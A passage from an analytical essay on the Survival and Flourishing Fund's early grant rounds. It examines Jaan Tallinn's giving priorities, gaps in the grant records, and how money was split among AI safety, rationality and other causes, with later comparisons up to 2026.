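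An organization may have a blank for a round because it didn't need a grant then, not because SFF's evaluators disliked it. On the 2020-H2 form, SFF asked applicants to choose a funding period of at least a year, and assumed that an organization with a full grant would not normally ask for more within that period. LessWrong may have skipped two rounds because it had enough money. MIRI was still counting on money from BERI in 2019, which gave it another reason to be absent that year. GCRI is the only recipient with grants in all four rounds.

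The ranking also depends on whether one counts projects or charities. CFAR received the money granted to LessWrong as well as its own, which brings its total to $1.254 million, more than any other charity on the list. MIRI also received the money for AI Impacts, which brings its total to $1.043 million. The table gives LessWrong and AI Impacts their own entries because they had their own staff and plans, and SFF evaluated them separately.

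Nearly all of this money was unrestricted. SFF labeled 90 of the 92 grants "general support", either for an organization or for a named project or person. The two exceptions were Tallinn's and McCaleb's grants to the Topos Institute in 2020-H2, which SFF labeled "conditional support" without stating the condition.

### Gaps in the record

The 2019 and 2020 grants on SFF's cumulative list add up to $7.225 million, which is $1.09 million too low because the list omits Tallinn's 15 grants from 2019-Q4. Those grants appear in SFF's original announcement, but the list includes only SFF's own 14 grants from that round. The total for 2019 is therefore $1.80 million on the list and $2.89 million with Tallinn's grants included. The lower figure is easy to mistake for the complete one because it is close to SFF's seed money of about $2 million.

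SFF does not explain the omission. Perhaps the list began as a record of grants from SFF's own account, and SFF added the other Funders only from 2020 onward. Because of the omission, the list shows only $10,000 of the $140,000 that ALLFED received in that round, and it leaves out six recipients, including the Topos Institute and the parliamentary group.

A second discrepancy concerns the $218,000 for the Research Scholars Programme. SFF's announcement of 2020-H2 attributes it to SFF, while the cumulative list gives the source as "SAF". SAF was the sister program for individuals, so a six-figure grant to the University of Oxford would have been strange for it. When SFF later explained the division of labor on its website, it sent people to the sister program, by then called SFP, for "smaller grants and service contracts". The round totals also favor SFF as the source. SFF's contribution to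 2020-H2 is $650,000 with this grant, the same as in the previous round, and $432,000 without it. "SAF" is probably a typing error, although SAF could have handled the payment for some administrative reason. The table at the start of this section counts the grant as SFF's, and the round's total is the same either way.

Two entries on the cumulative list have no receiving charity, although SFF required one. The announcement doesn't give one for Effective Thesis either. For the $21,000 grant to the Center for Applied Utilitarianism, the announcement gives the Centre for Effective Altruism, but the later cumulative list has "N/A". The arrangement with the charity may have fallen through, or SFF may have left out the name by mistake when it copied the list.

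All these figures are recommended amounts, and there is little outside evidence of what the Funders paid. MIRI credited its $300,000 of spring 2020 to BERI, so that sum isn't clear evidence of a payment by the Funders. The Topos Institute's *Supporters* page names Tallinn and McCaleb among the institute's major donors, so the institute probably received at least some of the money from both men. The page lists no amounts, so it can't confirm that the institute met the condition on its $295,000.

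## What the grants show about Tallinn's priorities

*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* announced a page that explained Tallinn's policies as a donor and committed him to giving, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency Ether. The minimum was $14.4 million in 2021, when the lowest price was $718.11, and $42 million in 2024, when it was $2,100. Because the formula used the year's lowest price, someone with 20,000 Ether could have kept the promise on any day of the year. Only "endpoint grants" count, meaning grants to groups that use the money themselves instead of passing it on. By his own count, Tallinn gave $22 million in 2021 and $51 million in 2024.

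For 2020 Tallinn reported $4.3 million, about twice his minimum, and said he had given it "mostly via SFF's grant rounds". The published lists credit him with $3.625 million in SFF's two rounds that year, or 84% of what he reported. Part of the rest may be the 50 bitcoins he gave Faculty AI in March 2020, according to Kahn, for work on nearer-term AI risks. SFF's own account contributed another $1.3 million to the two rounds. Together with Tallinn's grants, that makes $4.925 million, more than he reported, so he probably didn't count all of SFF's money as his own giving. But the Funders also may not have paid some of the year's grants until 2021.

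The formula made Tallinn's giving depend on the cryptocurrency market. His minimum grew almost sevenfold from 2020 to 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) forecast $9 million to $10 million, more than three times the forecast for the previous round. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that Tallinn thought more highly of the applicants than before.

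### What Tallinn said he wanted to fund

In an April 2021 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*, Tallinn ranked AI first among existential risks, synthetic biology second and "unknown unknowns" third. He included unknown unknowns because the ideas of AI risk and synthetic biology are both less than a century old, and the next century may bring another. He thought AI's lead was even larger when he also considered how neglected each problem was and how much anyone could do about it.

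Three years earlier, in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he had described synthetic biology as a close rival to AI as a risk, because it is cheaper and easier to use for destruction. But he said people can use their intelligence to control it, and he wasn't sure this would work against AI. He also said that he gave seed money to a variety of smart people who wanted to reduce existential risk, then gave more to those who stayed and became productive. Over about ten years he had supported between 10 and 20 organizations and projects. Almost all were nonprofits, because he believed that an organization pursuing both profit and the good of the world would have to sacrifice some of one for the other. In 2017 he had decided to give much more. He said, half-jokingly, that the human economy might not survive human-level AI, in which case there was no point in still having a fortune when money lost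 its meaning.

In 2021 a reader asked Tallinn whether he had lost interest in human life extension, given his earlier support for the Longevity Research Institute. He replied that he had always considered it less important than "civilisation's life extension", by which he meant reducing existential risk. He called both very important and was happy to support both, especially since they hardly compete for talented people.

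SFF's call for 2020-H2 applications linked to a statement of Tallinn's priorities. SFF's own priority was much less specific, a single sentence about humanity's "long-term prospects for survival and flourishing". SFF says that recommenders today don't have to follow a Funder's priorities and sometimes support work outside them. They probably had the same freedom in 2020.

### How the money compares

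The later grants fit well with Tallinn's ranking of AI. MIRI and CHAI received nothing in the 2019 rounds but 31% of all the money in 2020. In 2020-H2 they received 49% of the money credited to Tallinn.

CFAR and LessWrong together received 15% of the money in the four rounds, but 33% of SFF's money and only 4% of Tallinn's. The difference is partly due to 2019-Q3, when SFF's account was the only source, but without that round the two still received 29% of SFF's money. In each of the other three rounds, SFF gave more than Tallinn to whichever of them was on the list. The gap was widest in 2020-H2, when CFAR received $212,000 from SFF and $19,000 from Tallinn.

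Grouping all 92 grants roughly by each recipient's main work gives a fuller picture. Each recipient belongs to only one group, which includes all its grants, whoever the Funder was.

- AI safety research is research on how to make advanced AI safe or on how its development may unfold. It includes MIRI, CHAI, Ought, AI Impacts and Modeling Cooperation.
- Rationality covers training, discussion, tools and meeting places for people who want to reason better. It includes CFAR, LessWrong, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and the community space in Berkeley.
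- Wider existential-risk work covers groups that study other risks or several at once, work on AI policy or ethics, speak for future generations, or supply the field with people and services. The Future of Life Institute, 80,000 Hours, GCRI and BERI are here, and so is Median Group.
- Other causes are everything else, such as the Topos Institute, the Longevity Research Institute, charter cities and voting reform.

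| Group | All Funders | Tallinn | SFF | McCaleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | $2,196,000 (26%) | $1,896,000 (40%) | $240,000 (8%) | $60,000 (12%) |
| Rationality | $1,504,000 (18%) | $289,000 (6%) | $1,142,000 (37%) | $73,000 (15%) |
| Wider existential-risk work | $3,204,000 (39%) | $1,810,000 (38%) | $1,208,000 (39%) | $186,000 (37%) |
| Other causes | $1,411,000 (17%) | $720,000 (15%) | $510,000 (16%) | $181,000 (36%) |

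These are sums of the published grants. For 2020-H2, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page gives a total of $3.625 million. This is $20,000 more than its listed grants add up to, a difference too small to matter here.

Topos and Median Group are the hardest to classify, because their work bears on AI and on much else. Counting both as AI safety research raises that group's share of all the money from 26% to 35%, of Tallinn's money from 40% to 51%, and of SFF's from 8% to 9%. A stricter definition that keeps only MIRI, CHAI and Ought gives 37% for Tallinn and 4% for SFF. The two Funders therefore differ widely under all three definitions.

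80,000 Hours is also hard to classify, since it advises people on many careers. Counting it under other causes lowers SFF's share for wider existential-risk work from 39% to 25%, but Tallinn's only from 38% to 36%.

AI safety research received 40% of Tallinn's money over the whole period, but its share rose from 17% in 2019-Q4 to 35% in 2020-H1 and 52% in 2020-H2. The share for other causes fell from 30% to 13% and then 10%. This trend depends heavily on a few recipients, so it may not mean that Tallinn's interests narrowed. Without the single grant to CHAI, the share for AI safety research over the whole period would be 28%.

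The grants also fit the method Tallinn described in 2018. He funded 33 recipients, many of them small, over three rounds. Eleven received grants from him in more than one round, and eight of those received more in their last grant than in their first. The Future of Life Institute went from $30,000 to $347,000 and GCRI from $90,000 to $209,000. But the grants to Topos and Jason Crawford each rose by only $1,000, and some growth was to be expected because Tallinn was giving more overall by then.

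Synthetic biology fits much less well. It was second on Tallinn's list of risks, yet no recipient seems to have specialized in it. Some of the broader institutes studied it, and perhaps no specialist group applied. Such groups also had a much richer donor in Open Philanthropy. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky (2021) listed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative among the recipients of Open Philanthropy's major grants for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

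### Why the shares are weak evidence

Tallinn's curves were for Recommenders, not applicants, so a high share for AI safety may mean that he trusted Recommenders who cared about it, or only that those Recommenders found good applicants. Because he had the right to adjust the results, the final list is some evidence of what he was willing to pay for, but weaker evidence of what he would have picked alone.

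The Recommenders may well be why the early rounds favored rationality. Two of them, Habryka and Zhu, also managed the Long-Term Future Fund, which had favored CFAR over MIRI in its April 2019 grants, according to EA Funds. But this can't explain why SFF's money went to CFAR and LessWrong so much more than Tallinn's did, since both Funders used the same panel.

That difference is hard to interpret, because SFF's first $2 million or so was also Tallinn's. If all of SFF's money counts as his, AI safety research falls from 40% of his total to 27%, and rationality rises from 6% to 18%. It is unclear who filled in SFF's curves as a Funder, or whether that person's tastes differed from Tallinn's. The two accounts may also have affected each other. Once SFF had given CFAR $212,000, another dollar there was worth less. If the spreadsheet accounted for this, Tallinn's money would have gone elsewhere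 even if he liked CFAR just as much.

The split may also have had a tax reason. Tallinn said in 2018 that he couldn't easily give BERI more, because his share of its funding would become too big. A US charity that depends too heavily on one donor can lose its status as a public charity, but a grant from a DAF generally counted as public support even if one person had supplied the money. SFF's account would therefore have been a convenient way to fund organizations that already relied on Tallinn. Neither he nor SFF has given this as a reason.

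An organization also had to apply, at least from 2019-Q4 on. The Longevity Research Institute was the largest recipient in that round but did not appear in later ones, and Tallinn believed this was because it hadn't applied again. The lists don't include rejected applications, so an organization's absence is almost no evidence of what Tallinn thought of it.

### The test of 2021

The next round, 2021-H1, provides a rough check on the 4%. SFF was no longer a Funder, so an organization that had relied on its account needed money from Tallinn or McCaleb. CFAR and LessWrong received Tallinn's two largest grants, $1.207 million and $1.055 million, which together made up 24% of his $9.513 million in the round. If he had thought poorly of them, their funding should have collapsed.

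AI safety research received about the same. Tallinn recommended $1 million for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge, $898,000 for Critch's work at CHAI and $221,000 for AI Impacts. Together these made up 22% of his money, or 26% with two smaller projects on AI governance and strategy. These shares are much closer to the combined figures for Tallinn and SFF in 2019 and 2020 (27% for AI safety research and 18% for rationality) than to the figures for Tallinn alone (40% and 6%), so counting the two accounts as one donor's money seems to describe his giving better.

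This test also has weaknesses. The 2021-H1 round had a different panel, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund named four of its six members: Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka and Adam Marblestone. Habryka ran LessWrong, and Grace led AI Impacts. There is no evidence that either of them directed money to their own project, but another panel might have been less keen on both projects. The result is enough to reject the idea that Tallinn thought poorly of CFAR and LessWrong, but not to prove that they were his favorites.

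MIRI was missing from the 2021-H1 list, and CHAI received no general grant, probably because each had just received a large one.

### Open Philanthropy and the need for money

Open Philanthropy's grants could have reduced what MIRI and CHAI needed from other donors. Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million in grants across all its causes in 2020, and Karnofsky counted continued support for CHAI among the year's highlights in AI. In April 2020, MIRI announced that Open Philanthropy would give it about $7.7 million over two years. That averages about $3.85 million a year, more than half of what MIRI planned to spend in 2020.

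The Recommenders could take funding from other donors into account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked applicants on the 2020-H2 form which other donors they were approaching and how likely they were to succeed. It also asked about "conspicuously absent" funders, meaning past supporters who had stopped or reduced their giving. A big grant from elsewhere should lower the value of the next dollar on a Recommender's curve.

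Yet MIRI and CHAI were the two largest recipients in that round. Some Recommenders evidently thought that both could still use a lot of money, and perhaps the grants would have been larger without Open Philanthropy. Its support may instead have made them larger, because an expert donor's support can reassure evaluators who have little time. The amounts alone don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that SFF didn't simply leave the big AI safety groups to Open Philanthropy and fund only what it had missed.

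### The early recipients in 2026

SFF's main round of 2026 came to $63.64 million, almost eight times as much as the first four rounds combined. In 2025, Tallinn was the only Funder in a round of $34.92 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The call for 2026 again named only Tallinn, but the results include a second large donor, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. He presumably joined after the call, which would help explain why the round exceeded its forecast by so much.

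Of the six largest recipients of 2019 and 2020, only CFAR and LessWrong's team (now Lightcone Infrastructure) are on the 2026 list under their own names. Several smaller recipients are also on it.

| Recipient in 2026 | Tallinn | Tallinn's matching pledge | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Topos Institute | $6,000 | $418,000 | $219,000 |
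| ALLFED | $19,000 | $92,000 | $562,000 |
| BERI | $221,000 | – | $328,000 |
| AI Impacts | $112,000 | – | $239,000 |
| CFAR | $5,000 | – | – |

Moskovitz supplied most of the money for biosecurity and life extension. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, received $896,000 from him and $31,000 from Tallinn. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation received $1.168 million from Moskovitz and $1,000 from Tallinn, plus a matching pledge of $189,000, which Tallinn pays only if the foundation raises money from others.
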